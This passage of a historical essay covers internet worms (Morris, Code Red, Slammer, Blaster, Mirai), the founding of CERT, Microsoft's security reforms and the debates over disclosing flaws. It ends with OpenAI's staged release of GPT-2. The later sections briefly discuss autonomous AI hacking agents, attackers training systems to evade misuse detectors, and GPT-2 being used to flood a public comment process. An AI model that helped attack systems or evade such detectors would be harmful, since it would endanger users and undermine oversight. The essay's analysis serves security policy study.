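GAO was more worried about whether fixes reached the computers that needed them. More than a month later, several manufacturers reportedly still had no patch for the two flaws. One large manufacturer said that each fix required about a dozen patches for its various machines, that it did not know who all its customers were, and that distribution could cost millions of dollars. Many of the people who looked after the computers were researchers who did it part-time. Later that year, intruders broke into several sites through a third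 flaw, which Berkeley had patched in October. Mitre, a research organisation, had installed the patch on many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for the manufacturer to supply a patch for some of its machines.

### The founding of CERT

Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had created the internet's forerunner, had spent three days coordinating the response by telephone and did not want to do it again. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), a DARPA official and the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University reached an agreement on 14 November, twelve days after the attack. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 13 December. Spafford attributes the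 decision to create CERT to a separate break-in on 29 November, which may have sped up an existing plan.

CERT began with a coordination centre of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to take reports of attacks, put experts in touch with one another and pass on information about flaws and repairs. It gave people somebody to call, which they had badly lacked in November. Governments and companies around the world later set up similar teams. But CERT had no authority to make manufacturers write patches or universities install them.

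In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that prosecutors had never used in a case about a worm. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The technical lesson took much longer to learn. The look-up program had read its input with gets, a standard C function that never checks the length of what it reads. Spafford complained that gets was about to become part of the programming language's official standard. It did, and the standards committee didn't remove it until 2011. In CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), Spafford still complained about buffer overflows and networks that let an intruder move freely from one machine to the next.

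### Code Red, 2001

By 2001 the internet was a public network, and much of it ran on Microsoft software. On 18 June the security company eEye announced a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later.

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy mistakenly started its random-number generator from the same value, and so tried the same addresses in the same order. A version that fixed this mistake appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy in *Code-Red*. They could count the infected computers because they were watching a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of all internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so a sudden flood of requests there probably comes from a worm.

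Active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, although companies do not normally switch off their websites overnight. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers running web server software without their users' knowledge. Most of the computers they could classify had home or small-business connections.

The team also checked whether people patched machines that Code Red had already infected. These owners had more reason than most to act. The worm had a built-in timetable, and newspapers and television warned that it would start spreading again on 1 August. Even so, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% after the worm returned. By mid-August it was 66% in Britain and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea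 and 13% in China. The team blamed the low shares on poor communication with countries where people did not speak English.

### Slammer and the arithmetic of speed

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, and a smaller version that other companies built into their products. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that each copy at first tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

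With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, the formula above predicts that each copy finds a new victim every 14 seconds and that the number of infected machines doubles about every ten seconds. The same team reported a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The difference is small, and 75,000 is a minimum; a higher count would shorten the predicted time.

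At 8.5 seconds per doubling, a single infection grows to 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 18 seconds, if nothing slows it down. A more realistic calculation allows for attempts wasted on machines that already have the worm. In the standard model, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds. Infecting 90% of the machines means raising that ratio from 1 to 75,000 to 9 to 1, which takes just over 19 doublings, or about two minutes and 45 seconds.

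In practice, Slammer took up to ten minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. According to a set of slides on the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds or so for only about the first 40 seconds. Growth then slowed because the worm's copies were competing for the same connections and some networks collapsed under the traffic. After about three minutes, the worm was trying 55 million addresses a second across the whole internet, while 75,000 copies at their original speed would have tried 300 million.

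Slammer's traffic disrupted Bank of America's cash machines, emergency-call terminals near Seattle, and some airline flights, although the worm did not delete or steal anything. Network operators began to block it within an hour, which relieved the congestion but protected hardly any machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that no human response could be fast enough and that defences would have to work automatically.

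Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but it was awkward to install, and people whose database came bundled with another product often did not know they needed it. The worm also got into the network of Microsoft, which had unpatched machines of its own.

### Blaster reaches ordinary Windows users

In July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw in a part of Windows that lets programs on different computers request services from each other. Errata Security (2013), a security blog, recalls the wait for a worm that seemed certain to come. Code Red and Slammer had needed server software, but this flaw let an attacker take over a desktop computer running Windows as Microsoft had shipped it.

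Somebody published working attack code ten days after the patch, and Blaster, which reused that code, appeared on 11 August. Its author had also programmed it to flood a Microsoft update address with traffic. Many home users could not have downloaded the patch anyway, because their infected computers had too little bandwidth left to get online, a CERT manager told eWeek (*Blaster Worm on the Move*). Nineteen American research universities spent an average of almost $300,000 each on the cleanup over five weeks.

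Monitoring of unused internet addresses detected about 106,000 infected machines on the worst day. Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned eight million computers in January 2004 alone. Nobody has fully explained the difference, and the counts for the earlier worms may also be too low.

These outbreaks partly support the case for wide access, because outside researchers had found all three flaws and Microsoft had patched them before the worms appeared. But most of the people at risk never installed the patches, so finding more flaws would have done little to help them.

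### What Microsoft changed

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo about "trustworthy computing" on 15 January 2002, six months after Code Red. He wrote that when security conflicted with a new feature, "we need to choose security". The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 employees took security training and searched existing code for flaws.

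Slammer and Blaster spread after the memo because most customers were still running software Microsoft had written before it. Windows Server 2003, released a few months before Blaster, was an early improvement. It contained the flaw Blaster exploited, but Microsoft had built it with a compiler option that detects many buffer overflows. When the worm attacked one of these servers, the affected program shut down and the worm did not get in.

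In 2004 Microsoft made such precautions compulsory for most of its products under the name Security Development Lifecycle. Developers must list the ways someone might attack a program before they write it. They may not use functions such as gets, they run tools that look for known types of mistake, and they feed the program large amounts of malformed data to see if it breaks. A separate security team reviews the product before release.

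In October 2003 Microsoft also began releasing most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that companies could plan time to test and install them.

For home users, the most important change was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004. It switched on a firewall, which discards incoming messages that the computer did not request. A worm's first message is unrequested, so the firewall can stop a worm even if it exploits a previously unknown flaw. Windows XP had included a simpler firewall since 2001, but it was off by default. The new one interfered with some existing programs, and Microsoft accepted that disruption only when Windows already dominated the market, much as Anderson's economics would predict. The service pack also prompted users to turn on automatic updates.

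### Did infections fall?

In eWeek's *Sasser*, a look back at the May 2004 worm, a Microsoft manager pointed to a year without a big network worm. She credited the firewall, automatic updates and greater awareness of antivirus software, and said that 200 million customers now installed patches automatically.

Of the Blaster infections that Microsoft's tool removed from Windows XP, 79% were on the original version, 21% were on Service Pack 1 and almost none were on Service Pack 2, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Service Pack 2 included the patch for Blaster, so the difference mostly reflects the patch and doesn't show what effect the firewall or the new development rules had.

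*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Boscovich, Campana and colleagues, 2009) compared infections of all kinds in the first half of 2009. Windows Vista was the first desktop version that Microsoft developed under the new rules from the start. Computers running it had an infection rate 62% lower than computers with Windows XP when both had the latest service packs in the comparison, and 85% lower when neither had any. The report, written by Microsoft employees, warns that people who install service packs may also be more careful about what they open. That could explain some of the difference between service packs. People who bought new computers may also have differed from people who kept old ones.

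Conficker was a better test because it exploited a new flaw. Microsoft released the patch in October 2008, and the first version of Conficker appeared a month later, with fairly low success rates. A second version, released at the end of December, also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB sticks, which a firewall does not stop. Conficker went on to infect millions of machines. In early 2009 it was the most common threat on company computers but was not among the top ten on home computers. Boscovich and colleagues attribute this to companies' use of shared folders and removable drives. Companies also often delay patches to test them, and they open firewalls so that employees can share files. Home users may have been safer because they had left the default settings alone.

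In the same years, more households got broadband routers, most of which also block unrequested messages, and criminals found that they made more money when infections went unnoticed. By 2009, trojans were the largest category of malicious software in Microsoft's figures. These programs, which include fake antivirus products, trick people into running them. The reforms very probably made it harder for a worm to take over an ordinary Windows computer without its user doing anything. The evidence that they made Windows users safer overall is weaker, since attackers had other methods.

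### Mirai and the factory password, 2016

Home devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers are small computers, and by the mid-2010s people had connected many millions of them to the internet. Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same username and password, so the Mirai worm, which appeared in August 2016, could break in without exploiting a software flaw. It looked for devices that accepted remote logins and tried username and password pairs from a list of about 60, such as "admin" and "admin".

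*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used them as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that attack on command. In September 2016 they flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, one of the largest attacks recorded until then. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for parts of the day. The three young men behind Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017. They had started out in the business of attacking servers for the game Minecraft.

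Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but the worm could return within minutes if the password was still the same. On some devices, the owner had no practical way to change it. Many had no automatic updates, and some came from manufacturers that sold their parts under other companies' names. The owner of an infected camera might notice nothing while the attacks harmed Krebs, Dyn and their users, the same kind of problem Anderson had described in 2001.

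### The British and European device laws

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect for consumer devices on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. Manufacturers must give each device its own password or let the user set one. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and tell buyers how long security updates will continue. The law sets no minimum, so a company may promise only a short period. The regulator can fine companies up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

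The password rule would have stopped Mirai's original method if manufacturers had followed it everywhere. But about 40% of the devices that Antonakakis and colleagues traced were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, beyond the reach of a British regulator. A national law can help abroad when a manufacturer prefers to make one version for all markets. It doesn't protect devices people already own, however, and later variants of Mirai break in through software flaws as well as passwords. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Aisuru, another botnet of home devices, had launched an attack of 29.7 terabits a second, nearly fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs.

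The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more, including most software and almost anything with a data connection. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
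| 11 December 2027 | All remaining requirements, including secure default settings and security updates |

Manufacturers will normally have to supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user turns this off. Microsoft adopted largely these measures between 2002 and 2004, and European law will require them of other manufacturers more than eleven years after Mirai. The highest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

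### Zittrain's argument about open computers

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, thought that worms threatened more than the computers they infected. His book *The Future of the Internet* (2008) starts from the fact that a personal computer will run code from anyone. The manufacturer does not have to approve a new program or even foresee it, and the internet will carry whatever the program sends. Zittrain calls such technology "generative". It let amateurs and small companies invent things that no computer manufacturer had planned, including the web and free internet telephone calls.

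The same openness lets a stranger's worm run. Zittrain points out that the response to the Morris worm in 1988 was mild, consisting of a coordination team and appeals to ethics, because most people on the network knew and trusted one another. This mild approach could not last once criminals were making money from infected machines. Zittrain feared that people would eventually give up on open computers and buy devices that only the manufacturer could change, like the first iPhone in 2007, which accepted no outside programs.

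Zittrain saw two problems with this. Outsiders would invent less, because they would need permission. And if a manufacturer can change a device after selling it, others can force it to do so. In 2006, for example, an American court ordered the television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the video recorders its customers already had at home, although an appeal put the order on hold. Zittrain still wanted computers to be more secure. One proposal was a computer with two separate zones, one for important work and one for experiments. Another was for many users to pool information about what new programs did to their machines.

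Windows fared better than Zittrain feared. Service Pack 2 blocked uninvited messages but let people keep installing any program they liked. Apart from a few restricted models, Windows computers still allow this today, usually after a warning, and their worst worm problem has shrunk.

Much of the prediction came true on phones. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a few months after the book appeared, and let outsiders write programs if Apple approved each one. The restrictions seem to stop worms. The best-known iPhone worm, Ikee, spread in 2009 only among phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, installed a remote-login program and kept the default password, "alpine". Sophisticated spyware has still infected phones with the restrictions in place, generally to watch a few chosen people.

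Developers kept inventing and have written millions of apps, though nobody can count the ones they never started because they expected Apple to refuse. Zittrain's fear about control has proved more accurate. In 2019, Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, and in 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app under pressure from the Russian government.

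The cameras that Mirai infected were closed appliances that their owners could hardly alter, yet they were less safe than an ordinary Windows computer because nobody was maintaining them. The choice between open and secure therefore looks too simple. Zittrain worried about manufacturers keeping control of devices after the sale, but many makers of these cameras had neglected theirs. The British and European laws push manufacturers to take more responsibility, and automatic updates also give them more control over devices people already own.

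Governments and companies are still loosening some controls on which apps people can install and tightening others. Since March 2024, European competition law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. In August 2025 Google announced that most Android phones would eventually accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, citing malware. After complaints, it promised an exception for experienced users.

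## Publishing software flaws and attack tools, 1993 to today

Outside researchers helped Microsoft by finding the flaws behind these worms, but when researchers publish a flaw, worm writers also learn where to look. David Litchfield found the flaw in Microsoft's database software and showed attack code for it at a conference in August 2002. Slammer's author appears to have reused part of that code. By then, security researchers had been arguing for years about whether to publish flaws and attack code.

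### Bugtraq and the case against secrecy

In the early 1990s, someone who found a software flaw was supposed to tell CERT, which passed the report to the manufacturer and normally published nothing until a patch existed. CERT set no deadline for the patch. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with this process. Subscribers posted flaws in detail, often with working exploits, a practice known as full disclosure.

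Supporters of publishing flaws argued that secrecy lets manufacturers ignore them. A patch costs money and embarrasses the company, and customers can't demand a fix for a flaw they don't know about. Customers who know about a flaw can also protect themselves until a patch arrives, for instance by switching off the faulty program. Opponents replied that most intruders could not find flaws on their own, and that a published exploit gave them a way to attack before most customers had a patch. Both effects could be real, so the dispute depends on how much faster manufacturers patch published flaws and how many more attacks follow publication.

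### The alarm over SATAN

Dan Farmer was a student at Purdue when the Morris worm struck, and it inspired him to write a free program that checked computers for weaknesses. He later worked at CERT and Sun Microsystems. In December 1993 Farmer and Venema, in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, described how intruders got in and how to stop them. They also promised a program that would search for openings automatically, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It worked in four steps:

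1. The user enters the name of a computer or network in a web browser.
2. SATAN asks each computer which services it offers to others, such as file sharing.
3. It compares the answers with a list of known weaknesses.
4. It reports what it has found, with a tutorial on how to fix each problem.

SATAN reported security weaknesses but did not break into systems. *What SATAN Is* (1995) said that intruders had long exploited all of them. SATAN's developers also had more intrusive tools, which they did not intend to release. But as The Independent pointed out, the published warnings were hard to find and collate, so only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN made that information available to anyone who could install it.

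*Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) collected some of the reactions to SATAN's release. The head of the Defense Department's computer-security team said it was "like handing a gun to a 12-year-old". A security consultant compared it to giving out free rocket launchers at the local library. Farmer also expected some harm, saying, "Unfortunately this is going to cause some serious damage to some people."

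Farmer had recently joined the computer maker Silicon Graphics, which came under pressure to discipline him and fired him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. But Farmer told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he walked out after the company said he could give SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product or not release it.

SATAN came out on 5 April 1995. The same day, Silicon Graphics issued a list of patches for the weaknesses SATAN looked for. CIAC (1995), the US Energy Department's computer-security team, passed on the list. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), who had written a competing scanner, joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived, and doubted that many hackers would bother with such a large, slow program. That month, CERT warned in *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) that SATAN itself had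 a security flaw that could reveal a password.

### Did SATAN do any harm, or any good?

The records show no wave of attacks. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, studied 4,299 incidents reported to CERT from 1989 to 1995. Reports had risen by 41% to 62% in every earlier year but fell slightly in 1995. Scanners of any kind appear in only 2.6% of the incidents, but this is weak evidence that they were rarely used, because only 18% of the records mention any tool. Scanners appear in about one in seven of those. Howard also warns that the number of reports is a poor guide to the state of security.

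In July 1995, however, the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* described a large rise in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, and added that "programs to automate such attacks have become widespread". NFS was among the services that SATAN examined, according to a CERT advisory. But the summary doesn't mention SATAN, and an intruder using SATAN would have needed another program to break in.

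The benefit is also hard to find. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports a survey of about 2,200 computers, mainly hosts of prominent websites, conducted in November and December 1996. Nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had potentially serious weaknesses, about twice the rate among computers Farmer picked at random. Among 660 banks the figure was 68%, with 36% in the worst category, according to the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. These are upper limits, since Farmer did not try to confirm the weaknesses by breaking in.

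Farmer ran the survey with SATAN, a free program that any of these sites could have run on itself during the previous twenty months. Few seem to have been watching for such scans. His left traces in their logs, but *Testing methodology* reports that only three people wrote to him about them. The predicted disaster had not happened, but the free scanner had not made administrators careful, as had been hoped.

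### Metasploit and the move to deadlines

In 2003 the programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free program that, unlike SATAN, could break into computers. Until then, published exploits had been separate pieces of code, many of them unreliable. Metasploit divided an attack into an exploit, which gets into the computer, and a payload, which then runs there, so that users could combine different exploits and payloads. Professional testers use it to prove to doubtful managers that a flaw is dangerous, and criminals use it too. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, note that it gave many more people access to exploits but was still limited because its collection was fixed and a human chose the target. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept the basic version free.

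Software makers had meanwhile been pressing for restraint. In October 2001, after Code Red, the Microsoft security manager Scott Culp published an essay accusing people who posted exploits of "information anarchy". CERT had already moved toward disclosure in October 2000, when it began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, unless there was a good reason to change the date.

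A deadline of this kind became the usual compromise, now called coordinated disclosure. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a patch on the way. By Google's figures, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

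Bug bounties give researchers another reason to report flaws privately. Netscape offered one for its browser in 1995, and they became common after Google began paying for flaws in 2010. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013) that Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser over three years, which compared well with the cost of hiring researchers. However, some programmes forbid publication without the company's consent, so a company can decide not to fix a flaw and also stop the researcher from publishing it.

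### What publication does to patches and attacks

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, tested both sides' claims with several colleagues. For *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They found that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely as before to release a patch on any given day. If a maker had a 1% chance of patching each day before publication, for example, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code private.

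Investors may be part of the reason. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software company's shares fell about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and more if no patch was ready.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tracked attacks on roughly 300 software flaws in 2002 and 2003 using honeypots, which are computers that researchers connect to the internet for intruders to attack. Flaws that were both public and patched attracted the most attacks. When a patch appeared for a flaw nobody had published, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This is probably because attackers compare the old and new versions of the program, which reveals the flaw even if the software's maker says nothing. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

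Honeypots mostly catch indiscriminate attacks and are likely to miss a careful intruder who uses a secret flaw against a chosen target. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș looked for such intruders in data from 11 million Windows computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of about ten months before anyone published them. Secrecy had not protected those victims, but the number of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000 after publication.

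Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers published in full with flaws they first reported privately. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Publication speeds up both patches and attacks, which is an argument for giving the software's maker a limited time to fix a flaw before it is published.

### How long should the maker get?

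*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a software maker decides when to patch a flaw. In simplified form, the maker learns of the flaw on day 0 and releases a patch on day *t*, and the flaw becomes public on day *T* even if no patch exists. A faster patch costs more to produce, so the cost, *C*(*t*), falls as *t* grows. Users' losses, *L*(*t*, *T*), grow with *t*, and grow faster after day *T*. The maker bears only a share, *k*, of those losses, through unhappy customers and lost sales, so it chooses the *t* that minimises *C* + *kL*. The best date for the maker and users together minimises *C* + *L*. Since *k* is less than 1, the maker usually patches later than that date.

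In a hypothetical example of how a deadline helps, a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes. Attacks cost users $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of the cost of attacks.

| When the flaw becomes public | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the patch | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
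| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Immediately | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |

On day 60, delaying the patch by another day would save the maker about $1,000 in development. If the flaw stayed secret, the delay would add only $250 to the maker's share of the losses, so the maker would wait. With the deadline, the delay would add $2,250, so the maker would patch on time. Publishing the flaw immediately produces the fastest patch but by far the highest total cost.

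Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always lead to a better patch, and that the best period is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch. The example assumes that everyone installs the patch on the day it appears, but the worms showed that many users do not. Since 2021 Project Zero has allowed for this delay by normally waiting 30 days after a timely patch to publish the details.

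### Does finding flaws leave fewer to find?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether anyone should be looking for flaws at all. If a researcher finds a flaw and the maker patches it, attackers learn about it and attack everyone who has not installed the patch. If nobody had looked, attackers might never have found that flaw. The search is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the same flaw, or if the supply of flaws is shrinking. Rescorla examined the discovery dates of flaws in four operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate. This fits Anderson's calculation about a product with a million flaws.

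Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with seven and a half years of data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of flaws in its oldest code did become less frequent, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the flaws in that code to be reported. Few other projects have reviewed their code as persistently, so these results may be close to the best case.

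Estimates of how often two people find the same flaw vary. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated 15% to 20% within a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software. In a RAND study from the same year, Ablon and Bogart estimated about 6% from a private collection of over 200 secret exploits. At the lower rate, most flaws that a researcher reports would otherwise have stayed unknown to others for another year, but somebody else would have found about a third of them within seven years.

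Rescorla's comparison also leaves out the effect on future software. Microsoft changed how it wrote Windows after years of public embarrassment, and the new methods prevented flaws in later software. Rescorla was probably right that fixing one flaw at a time does little for a program that is full of them. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between software makers, users and a hacker, similarly concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort.

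### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Governments made one serious attempt to restrict the trade in attack tools. In the early 2010s, reports showed that repressive governments were using commercial spyware against their critics, and human-rights groups pressed for export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had tried to restrain encryption in the 1990s, added "intrusion software" to their export control list. The term covers software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data, changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, operating or delivering such software, and to the technology for developing it.

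Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that this wording could cover much ordinary security work, such as automatic scanners for flaws, while missing some real exploits. The US Commerce Department made the problem worse in May 2015 with its proposed version of the rules. The proposal named penetration-testing products, which testers use to break into systems with the owner's permission, and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities.

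Researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign software maker the details of a flaw in its own product. Companies with staff in several countries might need one for internal messages. Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague. The controls also exempted anything in the public domain, so a researcher could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to report it privately. This perversely favoured publication over private reporting, which is the first step in coordinated disclosure.

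The department withdrew the proposal in July 2015. American negotiators reopened the international text in 2016, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responding to attacks. They kept the concept of intrusion software, although the United States had wanted to remove it. American controls took effect in 2022, with broad exceptions for defensive work.

There is some evidence that the controls affected spyware sellers. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of one seller, Hacking Team. But the controls stop a sale only if the government granting the licences wants to stop it. Israel, which is not a member and applies the list voluntarily, approved sales of the phone spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

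### When publishing helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers should copy the disclosure habits of computer security. They set out the conditions that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The main conditions are below, with their example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

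| Publishing favours defenders if | Software flaw | Faked voice |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have learned it anyway | Often true, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less likely for the original research, though some could copy it |
| Attackers would struggle to use it | Depends on whether a working exploit comes with it | Depends on whether a finished tool comes with it |
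| Defenders would not have known otherwise | Often true, since programs have many hidden flaws | Less likely, since the misuse is fairly obvious |
| A good remedy exists | Usually a patch, often within weeks | No simple one, since people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| The remedy can reach everyone cheaply | Yes, with automatic updates | No, since people would have to change their habits |

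Publication most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can apply a discovery but could not have made it. A paper full of ideas helps skilled groups, while finished code helps beginners, as SATAN's critics had feared. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

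They consider software an unusually favourable case for disclosure. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The remedy was to replace the locks one building at a time, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible.

Much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits how people deal with one another. Automatic detection could help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid it. A detector for faked voices might also have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. They didn't measure this, and they left out the other benefits of open research. They also make patching sound easier than it was for most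 of the time security researchers were developing their habits, before automatic updates were common.

An AI system that finds flaws in software fits their argument less well, because the flaws it finds can still be fixed with a patch. Happe and colleagues nevertheless expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, since these agents take less skill to use than Metasploit did and choose many of their own actions. The number of flaws may matter as much, because coordinated disclosure developed when people found flaws one at a time. A small team of maintainers that receives hundreds of reports at once may be unable to fix them all in 90 days. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 when it gave chosen defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos.

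## GPT-2 and ChatGPT: holding a model back, then releasing to learn

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release all of it. The company called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and has since argued that releasing models step by step makes them safer.

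### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It wrote remarkably well for 2019 and could continue an opening sentence in the same style for a page. However, it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water, and only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing.

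OpenAI therefore published a version with 124 million parameters, 8% as many as the full model, and withheld the larger versions. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same model but expected few to do so at first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

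Meanwhile, four research groups studied the larger versions under a legal agreement. In one Cornell survey, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, three versions of the model scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest, so the largest was only slightly more credible than the middle one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

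OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. That isn't accurate enough to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would catch 95 of the GPT-2 articles but also flag 495 written by people.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding. This discussion had declined by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was building tools for misuse, but warned that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The strongest model was also unavailable for most of the monitoring period, so the lack of observed misuse is weak evidence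 of what an immediate release would have done.

One demonstration came close to real misuse. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-insurance proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew his comments.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it that month, ending OpenAI's six-month head start over the public. OpenAI held back its full version for another ten weeks, mainly to complete its test of a staged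 release.

### Whether the caution was a mistake

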